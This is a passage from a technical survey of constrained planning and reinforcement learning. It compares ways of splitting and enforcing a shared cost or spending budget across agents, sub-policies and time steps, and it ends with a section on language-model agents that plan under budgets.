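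Reallocation never overspent in 100 trials. It chooses an action only if the cost fits within the user's current share, and the shares never add up to more than the money left. A small excess is possible if the policy randomises. When a user loses interest, the next split can give that user's money to another user.

At a budget of 1,000, reallocation earned 369 (4.5%) more than the average-budget policy. The standard error is about 83, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The best average-budget policy should earn at least as much as any reallocation scheme, because a policy that never overspends also meets the budget on average, and under an average bound each independent user's policy can ignore the other users without losing value. Boutilier and Lu's suggestion that reallocation moved money to more promising customers therefore can't fully explain the difference. It probably comes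 from the calculation, for example from approximate value functions or different planning horizons.

At the larger budgets, the two policies differ by about 1% or less. In this model, then, reallocation keeps practically every run within a bound that would otherwise hold only on average, with almost no loss in performance.

### Why moving money can backfire

The result was very different in the model with 451,582 states:

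| Total budget | Budget met on average | Fixed share per user | Reallocation at every step | Uniform split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 113,358 | 112,879 | 99,236 | 106,373 |
| 25 | 157,228 | 157,442 | 142,047 | 149,175 |

Reallocation eliminated overspending but lost 12% of the value at the smaller budget and 10% at the larger one, which was worse than a uniform split that never changes. Boutilier and Lu don't explain the loss, but it seems to come from reallocating the budget. The limit on spending is an unlikely cause, because fixed shares are even more restrictive and lost almost nothing. Advertising has little influence on customers in this model, so spending per user varies little and a fixed share rarely limits it.

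One possible reason is errors in the value curves, which aggressive pruning had made rough. Reallocation uses these curves to compare users at every step, so it may keep sending money to whichever user's value the curves overestimate most.

De Nijs (2019) proves in *Resource-constrained Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* that repeating an advance split during the run can give arbitrarily poor results, because the policies don't account for what happens when an agent does or doesn't receive resources later.

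Suppose a budget of 6 has to cover two machines. Inspecting a machine costs 1. With probability 1/2 the inspection finds a fault, and the repair costs another 4 and earns 10. If too little of the budget is left for the repair, the machine stays in pieces, which loses 30. Each machine needs 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 units on average, so the budget seems to cover both, with expected earnings of 10.

After both inspections, 4 units are left. If both machines have faults, which happens a quarter of the time, the planner can repair only one and earns 10 − 30 = −20. If exactly one has a fault, which happens half the time, the planner earns 10. The average is ¼ × (−20) + ½ × 10 = 0. Inspecting only one machine earns 5 on average and always leaves enough budget for any repair needed. With a larger penalty, reallocation does worse than not inspecting. Advertising has no such penalty, but early advertisements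 may be wasted if the later ones never follow.

De Nijs's remedy is an arbiter, a program that changes the agents' actions whenever those actions would together exceed a limit. To account for the arbiter during planning, the algorithm simulates it together with all the agents and computes each agent's best response to the expected outcome.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

A planner can avoid replanning by deciding beforehand what to do for every amount of budget that might be left. The state then consists of the ordinary state and the remaining budget, and a policy chooses an action for each pair. The earlier plan in which B uses its fast sub-policy only if A has done no damage is a policy of this kind.

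Sootla and colleagues used this idea in Sauté RL (2022), a reinforcement learning method for budgets that must hold on every run. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026), the reward becomes minus infinity once the remaining budget falls below zero. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with a larger set of states.

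That set can become very large. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks that end when a resource, such as a robot's battery, runs out. With 100 ordinary states and a budget of 50 measured in steps of 0.1, there are about 50,000 combined states. A second budget of the same size raises this to 25 million. The learner doesn't have to discover how the budget changes, since each cost is subtracted from it, but the planner still needs an action for every combined state. Chen and colleagues think this computation is probably unavoidable.

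Subtraction works for a hard bound but can fail for a bound on the average. Suppose each push at the stuck door does 1 unit of damage and the budget is 2.5 units. The robot needs two pushes on average, so the task fits the budget. After one failed push, subtraction leaves 1.5 units, but the robot still needs 2 on average. It now has no permitted action, even though a failed first push is not unusual.

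Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, replace subtraction with a different update. Let M(s, a) be the least expected damage from taking action a in state s and being as careful as possible afterwards, and let M(s′) be the least expected damage from the next state s′ onwards. If the current budget is b, the agent may take only actions with M(s, a) ≤ b. Leaving out discounting, its next budget is

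b′ = M(s′) + ( b − M(s, a) ).

The next state's budget is the minimum it needs plus the slack the agent had before. At the door, the budget is 2.5 and the minimum is 2, so the slack is 0.5. If the push fails, the new budget is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the robot can push again. If the door opens, the new budget is 0.5. The damage from the push plus the average new budget is 1 + ½ × 2.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 2.5, which equals the budget before the push.

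Brahmanage and Kumar prove that an agent following this rule always has a permitted action and meets the original bound on average, provided the initial budget covers the minimum expected damage from the start. A single run can still exceed that bound. For example, after ten failed pushes, the robot has done 10 units of damage and again has a budget of 2.5.

The rule can also be too cautious, because it gives the same slack to every next state instead of putting it where it saves the most time. In the example where A or B follows with equal probability, the rule gives 2 units to each when the budget is 3, so the plan takes 26.5 minutes instead of 22.5. In a simulated grid world, Brahmanage and Kumar's method earned only a little less reward than the optimal solution of a linear program, and the gap closed as the agent's movements became more predictable.

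Yu and colleagues use a softer version of Sauté RL's penalty for tasks that continue indefinitely and have a limit on average cost per step. The state tracks how far past spending exceeds the allowance. While spending is below the allowance, further costs carry no penalty. As the excess grows, the penalty per unit of cost rises to a fixed maximum. With their learning algorithm, total overspending after T steps grows roughly as √T, so average overspending per step tends to zero.

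A much cruder rule divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining steps. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses this equal share as a limit on the next action and substitutes a safer action if the proposed one exceeds it. As long as a safe enough alternative always exists, the run can't exceed the budget, because no step may use more than what is left. But with 4 units left and ten steps to go, the rule blocks any action that does more than 0.4 units of damage, even if all the later steps would be harmless.

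In four simulated driving tasks, Tomashevskiy's filter reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. The filter became stricter in dense or rapidly changing traffic. The comparison was with the same driving policy without a filter, so it doesn't show how much the budget rule contributed.

### Bounds that look back and bounds that look ahead

McMahan and Zhu's anytime constraints require the cost so far to stay within the budget at every moment. If costs are never negative, this is the same as a hard bound on the whole run. The two differ when a resource can be refilled. A robot that uses 6 units of charge and then regains 3 has a net use of only 3, but it can't follow this plan with a 4-unit battery. In general, a policy for such constraints has to consider the accumulated cost as well as the current state.

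Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require that after every history that can occur, the expected discounted cost from then on is at most θ(s), a limit that depends only on the current state s. One of their motivating cases is a robot entering a crowded area, where a low expected risk of collision over the whole trip is not enough if the risk from that point on is high.

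What the agent has already spent doesn't count toward the limit. Suppose the limit is 4 in every state of the two-part plan, without discounting. The 23.5-minute plan is allowed because its expected future damage is 4 at the start and 4 when the robot reaches B. A run that reaches B totals 6 without breaking any limit. A detour that the robot takes one time in ten and that does 40 units of damage would satisfy a limit of 4 on average damage, but not a limit of 4 in every state.

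A policy may now need to depend on earlier states as well as the current one. In Gan and Mandal's example, the agent starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and moves to s₃. There it can choose action a, with reward 0 and cost 0, or action b, with reward 1 and cost 1, and then it stops. The cost limits are θ(s₁) = 0 and θ(s₂) = θ(s₃) = 1.

A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities in a state however the agent got there. It can never choose b in s₃ because that would break the limit for runs that start in s₁, so it earns nothing. A policy with memory can choose a after s₁ and b after s₂. This meets every limit and earns γ/2 on average, where γ is the discount factor.

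Stationary policies are also hard to optimise. Gan and Mandal prove that finding a nearly optimal one is NP-hard, even if small violations of the constraints are acceptable. The proof encodes a logic puzzle that involves setting each variable to true or false so that every clause, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₄", holds. The agent starts at a random clause, picks one of its three terms and goes to the state for that variable, where its action stands for "true" or "false". The rewards and limits are set so that a clause earns its full reward only if the chosen term is true. A stationary policy has to give each variable the same value for all clauses, so finding the best one would solve the puzzle. A policy with memory can treat a variable as true for one clause and false for another, so finding the best one doesn't require solving the puzzle.

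This freedom makes a polynomial-time method possible, even though the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. For each state, the method computes the set of pairs of expected reward and expected cost that some permitted policy can achieve from there:

1. Start each state with a square of pairs large enough to include everything achievable.
2. Keep a pair only if its cost is within the state's limit and some choice of action probabilities, followed by pairs still in the next states' sets, produces it.
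3. Repeat the second step until the sets stop shrinking.

The usual proof of convergence fails here, as it does for Carrara and colleagues' budgeted updates. Gan and Mandal instead use the fact that the sets only shrink and never lose an achievable pair. They prove that the sets' limit is exactly the achievable set.

During execution, the agent keeps one target pair. At each step, a small linear program turns the target into action probabilities and a new target for each possible next state. In the three-state example, the agent arrives in s₃ with a target of (0, 0) if it came from s₁ and (1, 1) if it came from s₂, and the target determines the action. Boutilier and Lu's assigned budgets have the same role, but the target here includes reward as well as cost.

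To finish in finite time, the method rounds the sets to a grid. The resulting policy earns at most ε less than the best one and violates each limit by at most δ. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial, but the grid can be large, and each additional kind of cost adds a dimension to it. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the grid has about 4 million points per state. Gan and Mandal's program searches for the corners of each set instead of checking every point. On an example with four states and five actions, it converged after 37 rounds.

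### Replanning only when the risk grows

When several agents share a limit at each time step, an average-bound policy may exceed it at any moment. Replanning at every step can prevent this, but it takes a lot of computation and communication. De Nijs and Stuckey (2020), in *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, replan only when they have to. Their method starts from the mixtures of policies that column generation finds, and continues as follows:

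1. Draw one policy for each agent from its mixture. If the agents' next actions would together exceed the limit, draw again.
2. Simulate the chosen policies to estimate the mean and standard deviation of total consumption at each future step.
3. During the run, keep these policies until their next actions would break the limit, or until expected consumption at some future step has moved at least α standard deviations away from the estimate.
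4. Then run column generation again from the current state, starting with the old prices, and return to the first step.

If repeated draws find no safe combination, the method gives each agent the policy with the lowest immediate consumption. The guarantee applies to limits at each instant, with one limit active at a time.

Replanning less often saves time and can also improve the result. Only combinations of policies that stay within the limit are accepted in a draw, so the selected policies tend to use little, and every new draw makes the agents somewhat more cautious. In a test with electrically heated houses that shared a power supply, the agents earned the most when α was set to infinity, so that they replanned only to prevent an immediate violation.

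In a test with planetary rovers, more frequent replanning had the opposite effect and increased the reward. A rover had a 5% chance of breaking down on a move that used a shared resource and a 20% chance on a move without it. De Nijs and Stuckey suggest that replanning helped because it reassigned resources from broken rovers to working ones. They chose α = 1.5 for this test to balance reward against computing time.

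On heating problems small enough to solve exactly, conditional replanning came very close to the optimal reward in a fraction of the time. On larger problems, policies that met the limits only on average regularly exceeded them. Conditional replanning stayed within the limits and was much faster than replanning at every step.

### Keeping a reserve

Agents that can't communicate during the run can't redistribute what is left, but they can plan for a lower limit than the real one. De Nijs and colleagues proposed this in 2017, using Hoeffding's inequality to decide how much lower the limit should be. If n independent agents each use either 0 or 1 unit, and their average total is at most L − t, the probability of exceeding L is at most

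exp( −2t² / n ).

For 100 agents and a permitted probability of 5%, the reserve t is about 12.2, so a real limit of 50 becomes a planning limit of about 38. The reserve grows only with the square root of the number of agents. For 10,000 agents and a limit of 5,000, it is about 122, or 2.4% of the limit, compared with 24% for 100 agents.

Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for any probability that each agent uses the resource. If all 100 agents are equally likely to use it, a planning limit of about 42 is low enough. The 2017 method therefore starts from the Hoeffding limit and raises it gradually until violations in simulation reach the permitted rate. In de Nijs and Stuckey's tests, with a permitted rate of 5%, this made violations much rarer than under an average bound. But the agents earned less reward than with replanning, and the many simulations made planning slower.

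### What each guarantee costs

The two-part plan allows a direct comparison. In this table, the robot again needs B half the time and all sub-policies are deterministic:

| Guarantee | Average minutes | Damage on the worst run |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4 units of damage on average | 23.5 | 6 |
| At most 4 units of expected future damage at every point | 23.5 | 6 |
| At most 4 units on every run | 27.5 | 4 |
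| At most 2 units from each part on every run | 29.5 | 4 |

The last row takes the average amount that the 23.5-minute plan spends on each part and makes it a strict limit. Compared with one hard limit for the whole plan, this adds 2 minutes without making the worst run any safer. Boutilier and Lu's fixed shares add the same kind of restriction, which greatly worsened results in their small model but barely affected them in the large one, where spending varied little.

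A reserve would often be a good compromise for the advertiser because it loses little value. With a budget of 10,000 in the small model, reducing the chance of overspending from about one half to 5% means leaving roughly 790 units unspent on average, if total spending is approximately normal. The last 5,000 units of the budget add only 2,418 to the value, and later units add less than earlier ones, so the reserve lowers the value by at most about 380, or 2%. Reallocation lost only 1% at this budget and never overspent, but the advertiser has to track every user and redivide the money at each step.

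In the larger model, holding back a reserve looks better than reallocation. The average-budget policy overspent in 14 of 50 trials, but by more than 4% in only four. Since value is concave in the budget, and assuming it isn't negative when the budget is zero, holding back 5% of the budget loses at most 5% of the value, while reallocation lost at least twice that.

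## Learning the split when the model is unknown

Most of the methods so far require knowing in advance how actions change the state and what they cost. If the sub-policies have to learn this by trial and error, the planner has only estimates of their budget-value functions. Suppose B's fast sub-policy does 8 units of damage on half its runs and none on the rest. The planner needs about 250 runs to estimate the average of 4 to within half a unit with 95% confidence. It needs a similar estimate for every sub-policy it compares, and the runs may do real damage.

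The sub-policies also change as they learn. In the two-part plan with Δ = 4, suppose B has so far found only a 25-minute route that does 4 units of damage, not the 15-minute one. The plan then seems to take 20 + 25 = 45 minutes if B gets the whole budget, compared with 43 for the equal split. If the planner chooses the equal split, B trains only with a limit of 2 units, so it may never find the 15-minute route, which would shorten the plan to 35 minutes.

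An error in one part's cost estimate can also use up another part's budget. With Δ = 6, the best plan gives 2 units to A and 4 to B. If A's sub-policy actually uses 3 units, the plan exceeds the bound even though B stays within its share. Under a hard bound, B has only 3 units left and must use its 27-minute sub-policy instead of the 15-minute one.

### Charging every learner the same price

Learners can do without these estimates if they all pay a common price, as in the Lagrangian methods. The price follows the same rule as before, but it now depends on a measured total cost:

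1. Train every part for a while at the current price.
2. Run the parts together and measure their average total cost.
3. Adjust the price by how far this total is from the bound, and return to step 1.

As in Meshram and Kaza's algorithm, the price has to change slowly, and the learners may exceed the bound until it settles.

*Constrained MARL for Coexisting TN-NTN Resource Allocation* (Le, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses prices like this in a simulated mobile network. Two base stations on the ground and one on a drone share a frequency band, and each has up to 320 subchannels to assign to as many as 30 users. The goal is to carry as much data as possible while giving every user at least 2 megabits per second. A single agent in charge of a large station would have 31³²⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁷) possible assignments, so Le and colleagues use eight agents per large station, with 40 subchannels each. A user's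 data rate is the sum of what these agents provide, so they have to meet the minimum jointly.

This network has a separate penalty weight for each user instead of one for a global budget. All the agents use the same weight for a given user's shortfall below the minimum, and each update raises that weight in proportion to the measured average shortfall. A surplus counts as zero shortfall, so the weight can never fall. If the untrained agents serve a user badly, that user's weight therefore stays high for the rest of training.

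A common price could make every agent respond to the same shortfall at once, like the robots whose conflicting corrections left their package stuck. In this network, a station's agents decide one after another. Each has an estimate of the data rate that earlier agents have already provided to each user, so later agents can fill the remaining gaps.

Le and colleagues compared their method with two standard learning algorithms that use one agent per station. With 160 or 320 subchannels per station, the standard algorithms failed to learn, while the new method kept improving. The new method carried the most data in a simulated half-hour with users arriving, moving and leaving. Le and colleagues describe violations of the minimum rate as low, but not every user received that rate at every moment. The comparison mainly shows the benefit of smaller agents rather than of the prices.

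They also state a theorem that the joint policy is optimal if each group of agents finds its own best policy. But the theorem assumes that every user already gets the minimum rate, so it doesn't guarantee that rising prices will bring users up to that rate.

### Fixing the shares or tuning them

Dividing the budget into explicit shares before training gives each learner its own fixed limit. *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* does this for fleets of up to 1,000 robots that wear out and share a repair budget. The method forms one group per technician and mixes robots that fail early with others that last longer, which makes the groups similar enough to receive budget shares in proportion to their size. A single policy, trained on many groups and budgets, then adapts to each group.

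With 100 robots and 30 technicians, the first failure came after 80.8 steps on average, compared with 37.7 for random groups. With 1,000 robots, the averages were much closer, at 35.0 and 32.6 steps. It is unclear how much the budget mattered, because the reported average of 28.8 repairs for the 100-robot fleet could be for the whole fleet or for each group. If it is for the whole fleet, the fleet used very little of its budget of 1,000, but if it is for each group, each used most of its share of about 33.

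Shares in proportion to size make less sense when the parts have different jobs. Lei, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained two four-legged robots to carry an object between them through a gate 1.5 metres wide. The robots share a cost for collisions and for moving in opposite directions along the object, and its expected total must not exceed u. Each round of training works roughly as follows:

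1. Estimate the team's expected cost under the current policies. Subtract it from u to get d, the amount by which the next update may raise the cost. (If the team is over the limit, d is negative and the update has to lower the cost.)
2. Split d into two limits, c_a and c_b, that add up to d.
3. Update the two policies one after the other, in random order. Each update seeks more team reward while keeping the robot's estimated addition to the cost within its limit. Each robot has its own price to enforce this.
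4. Score the result by the team's reward minus its cost, suitably weighted, and use the score to choose the next pair of limits.

Step 3 requires a way to attribute the shared cost to each robot. Let V be the expected cost under the current policies, and let Q(a₁, a₂) be the expected cost if the first robot to be updated takes action a₁ and the second takes a₂. Let Q₁(a₁) be the expected cost if only the first robot's action is fixed. Then

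Q(a₁, a₂) − V = [ Q₁(a₁) − V ] + [ Q(a₁, a₂) − Q₁(a₁) ].

The first bracket is the first robot's share of the change in cost, and the second bracket is the other robot's. The shares always add up to the total change, but each robot's share depends on the order. Suppose the robots collide, at a cost of 1, only when both turn left, and each currently turns left half the time. Then V is 1/4. If both turn left, the first robot's share is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 and the second's is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Randomising the order evens out the shares over many updates.

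Lei and colleagues choose the limits using Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow and noisy to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the scores of earlier splits, then tries the value of c_a with the highest expected improvement over the best score. The model uses only recent scores because older ones become outdated as the robots learn. The search has to find only one number for two robots, and each additional robot would add another.

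The search doesn't use the robots' separate Lagrange multipliers, which could help improve the split. When the model is known, all sub-policies have the same multiplier at the best split, so a higher multiplier for one robot suggests that it should get a larger share of the budget.

Lei and colleagues tested five methods in 30 simulated runs each:

| Method | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the target |
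|---|---|---|
| Penalties only, same policy for both robots | 27 | 3 |
| Penalties only, separate policies | 25 | 5 |
| Equal limits, separate policies | 2 | 16 |
| Tuned limits, same policy for both robots | 0 | 2 |
| Tuned limits, separate policies | 0 | 30 |

Under equal limits, 12 of the 14 failed runs had no collision, but the robots didn't get through the gate in time. It looks like each robot was too cautious under its own limit. Tuning the limits solved this only when each robot had its own policy. Perhaps robots that share a policy can't make much use of different limits.

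(The reported times are less reliable. Runs that don't reach the target in time count as 35 seconds, so a method with 28 such runs should average at least 32.7 seconds, but the reported figure is 32.0.)

Lei and colleagues report collisions but no numerical value of u, so these results don't directly show whether the bound held. Even with no collisions in 30 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. The trained robots also carried a 1.2-metre object through a real gate 1.2 metres wide, around a bend in a corridor and between scattered obstacles.

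According to the theory behind the method, the cost after an update is at most the old cost, plus each robot's estimated addition, plus a term that grows with the change in the policies. The training limits leave out the last term because the changes are supposed to be small. But its coefficient is 4γM / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and M is the most that an action can change the expected cost. For γ = 0.99, this is 39,600M, so even a small change in policy could matter. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the algorithm as Lei and colleagues use it.

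### Choosing a share along with each subgoal

A high-level policy can also learn to choose shares during the run. In 2025, Feng and colleagues introduced WS-option, which chooses a budget for each stage and leaves a low-level policy to spend it. Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, argue that the low-level policy needs a subgoal as well as a budget, so their planner chooses a subgoal first and then a budget for it.

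Kaza, Anantharaman and Meshram (2025), in *Hierarchical Decentralized Stochastic Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example of what can go wrong when a local controller receives only a budget. A process is in either a poor or a good state, and its controller has enough budget to act at every step. In both states, acting earns 0.25 more immediately than not acting, but in the poor state it makes recovery less likely. A controller that considers only the current step always acts. The best long-run policy does not act in the poor state. Starting from that state, it earns a total value of 74.5, compared with 66.3 for always acting.

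Kaza and colleagues assume a known model, which lets them prove that optimal policies exist and that their algorithms converge. They also prove that joint planning never does worse than letting each controller optimise its own period, and they bound the difference.

Wang and colleagues' planner has to learn the model. At each high-level decision, it does the following:

1. A neural network compresses the current state into a short list of numbers.
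2. A tree search simulates sequences of subgoals, using a learned model of where each subgoal leads, and chooses one of 32 learned subgoals.
3. A budget policy draws a whole number from zero up to the remaining budget. Larger numbers have zero probability.
4. A low-level policy takes at most that many actions in pursuit of the subgoal.

The budget policy learns from the reward earned in the current stage plus the search's estimate of the next state's value. If an early stage spends too much, less is left for later stages, so this estimate should fall. The planner can therefore balance current and future spending without a separate budget-value function for every subgoal.

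The search compares only the 32 subgoals. If it also compared budgets, then with 70 units left it would have to evaluate 32 × 71 = 2,272 combinations of subgoal and budget at each decision. It therefore predicts each subgoal's average result under the budgets that the budget policy currently tends to choose. These predictions become outdated when the budget policy changes.

The planner splits the budget equally for the first three rounds of training so that the budget policy doesn't learn from completely untrained sub-policies. Feng and colleagues went further and froze the budget policy until the low-level policy had nearly converged.

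Wang and colleagues tested their planner on two tasks with 500 people or locations. In one, an advertiser can recruit a limited number of people over several days, and the recruits may influence others in their network. In the other, a route-planning task, an agent chooses cities to visit for profit, and the profits change at random. Under the simple rule in the table, the advertiser recruits equal numbers each day, choosing people by their expected immediate influence, and the route-planning agent always visits the most profitable city within reach.

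| Task, days and total budget | New planner | WS-option | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, 10 days, 50 | 286.1 | 268.2 | 272.3 |
| Influence, 10 days, 60 | 303.5 | 280.4 | 293.8 |
| Influence, 10 days, 70 | 324.2 | 301.5 | 313.7 |
| Influence, 20 days, 10 | 161.7 | 123.0 | 150.4 |
| Routes, 10 days, 50 | 29.8 | 16.1 | 17.2 |
| Routes, 10 days, 60 | 30.4 | 17.0 | 21.9 |
| Routes, 10 days, 70 | 31.6 | 13.0 | 23.6 |
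| Routes, 20 days, 10 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 4.9 |

In the influence task, dividing the budget equally across days and using a sensible rule to choose people beat WS-option's learned budgets in all four cases. The new planner beat the equal split by only 3% to 8%. Its advantage was much larger in route planning, where a budget alone doesn't determine which way the low-level policy should go.

Other tests isolate the effect of choosing the budget to suit the subgoal. Choosing it this way raised the route-planning score from 17.0 to 22.8 with a budget of 70 over 10 days, before Wang and colleagues added their specialised training of the learned model. In the influence task, the score rose only from 309.5 to 314.7, within the margin of error.

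The agent can't exceed the total budget, because every action uses exactly one unit and no share is larger than what is left. This guarantee depends on knowing in advance how much of the budget each action uses. The route-planning task also has a daily distance limit, which the agent can exceed, but it then incurs a penalty. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the chosen subgoal can be than the best one, given the errors in the learned model, but the bound doesn't show that the subgoal's budget is a good one.

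### Safe subgoals without shares

Instead of dividing the budget, a planner can also choose subgoals that keep the robot away from danger. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) does this with a method called ITES. Its high-level policy chooses a new subgoal every few steps, and the low-level policy, which has no budget of its own, tries to reach it.

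Training steers the high-level policy towards subgoals that a learned model classifies as safe. A safe subgoal may still be dangerous to reach, for example if it is behind an obstacle, so training also penalises the expected cost up to the end of the run. A single weight scales this penalty and increases while the expected cost exceeds the limit d. The low-level policy uses a learned model of the environment to simulate a few steps ahead, and training penalises it for moves that lead to dangerous states.

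The price update compares expected future cost with the full limit, without subtracting the cost the robot has already incurred. In this respect, it is more like Gan and Mandal's bounds on future cost than a running budget.

Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES on a simulated four-legged robot in two mazes and on a robotic arm that pushes an object. Each step in a danger zone costs 1:

| Task | Limit d | Average cost | Success rate |
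|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 88% |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 183 ± 16.5 | 35% |
| Pushing an object | 25 | 12.8 ± 0.9 | 42% |

ITES also kept average cost within the limit in three simpler navigation tasks. In the C-shaped maze, the non-hierarchical methods that met the limit never reached the goal and were safe mainly because they hardly moved. A fairer baseline is a hierarchical method that penalizes cost but lacks ITES's learned safety checks. It reached the goal in this maze about as often as ITES, but ITES reduced cost violations by 42%.

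There is no proof that ITES meets the cost limit, and its costs in the C-shaped maze varied widely around their average of 15.2. If 17.3 is the standard deviation across the five training runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five costs between 0 and 25 with that average can't have a standard deviation above 13.7. Gorbov and colleagues nevertheless say that ITES met the limit consistently.

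### Budgets for language-model agents

Language models can also plan tasks with a shared budget, such as a holiday whose days all draw on the same money. In *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026), a coordinator assigns each day a city and a suggested budget, and separate planners then work on several days at once. A monitor adds up their spending and rejects any booking that would exceed the total. If a planner can't find a feasible plan for its day, it reports the estimated shortfall, and the coordinator revises the overall plan.

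The daily budgets are only suggestions, so a planner that books early could spend money intended for another day. Even so, removing the coordinator hurt performance more than removing the monitor. On validation trips, the full system met every requirement 52.8% of the time, compared with 43.2% without the monitor and 39.8% without the coordinator.

On 1,000 test trips, Bui and colleagues' system met every requirement 52.7% of the time, compared with 44.0% for a sequential planner with the same language model, training method and tools. On five-day trips, the sequential planner stayed within the budget 98% of the time on day 1 but only 42% on day 5, while Bui and colleagues' system went from 99% to 91%. The 91% should be 100% if the monitor rejects all overspending. One possible reason for the gap is that the monitor relies on costs from the planners' own proposals, and those costs may be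 wrong.

A single agent can also learn to manage its budget without a coordinator. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* compares eleven training objectives for the text-based agents mentioned earlier, whose budgets limit steps, calls to other software or generated text. Before this training, the larger model completed only 37% of coding tasks within a budget of 36 steps.

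Giving no reward to runs that overspent worked surprisingly well. The rate of success within the budget was on average 3.3 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. The gap was 7.6 points when training runs stopped as soon as the budget ran out, probably because the agents then had no examples of overspending to learn from. Agents generally kept to the budget most reliably when overspending earned a reward of −1, but their success rate was 6.0 points below the best, perhaps because they became too cautious.

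The smallest average gap, 2.9 points, came from combining a penalty for the amount overspent with a penalty for how often the agent overspends. The weight on the second penalty is learned separately for each training budget. With one shared weight, an agent could overspend on tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones.

None of the objectives made agents stay within every budget, and there is no proof that they would. A user who needs a hard limit still has to stop the agent when the budget runs out.
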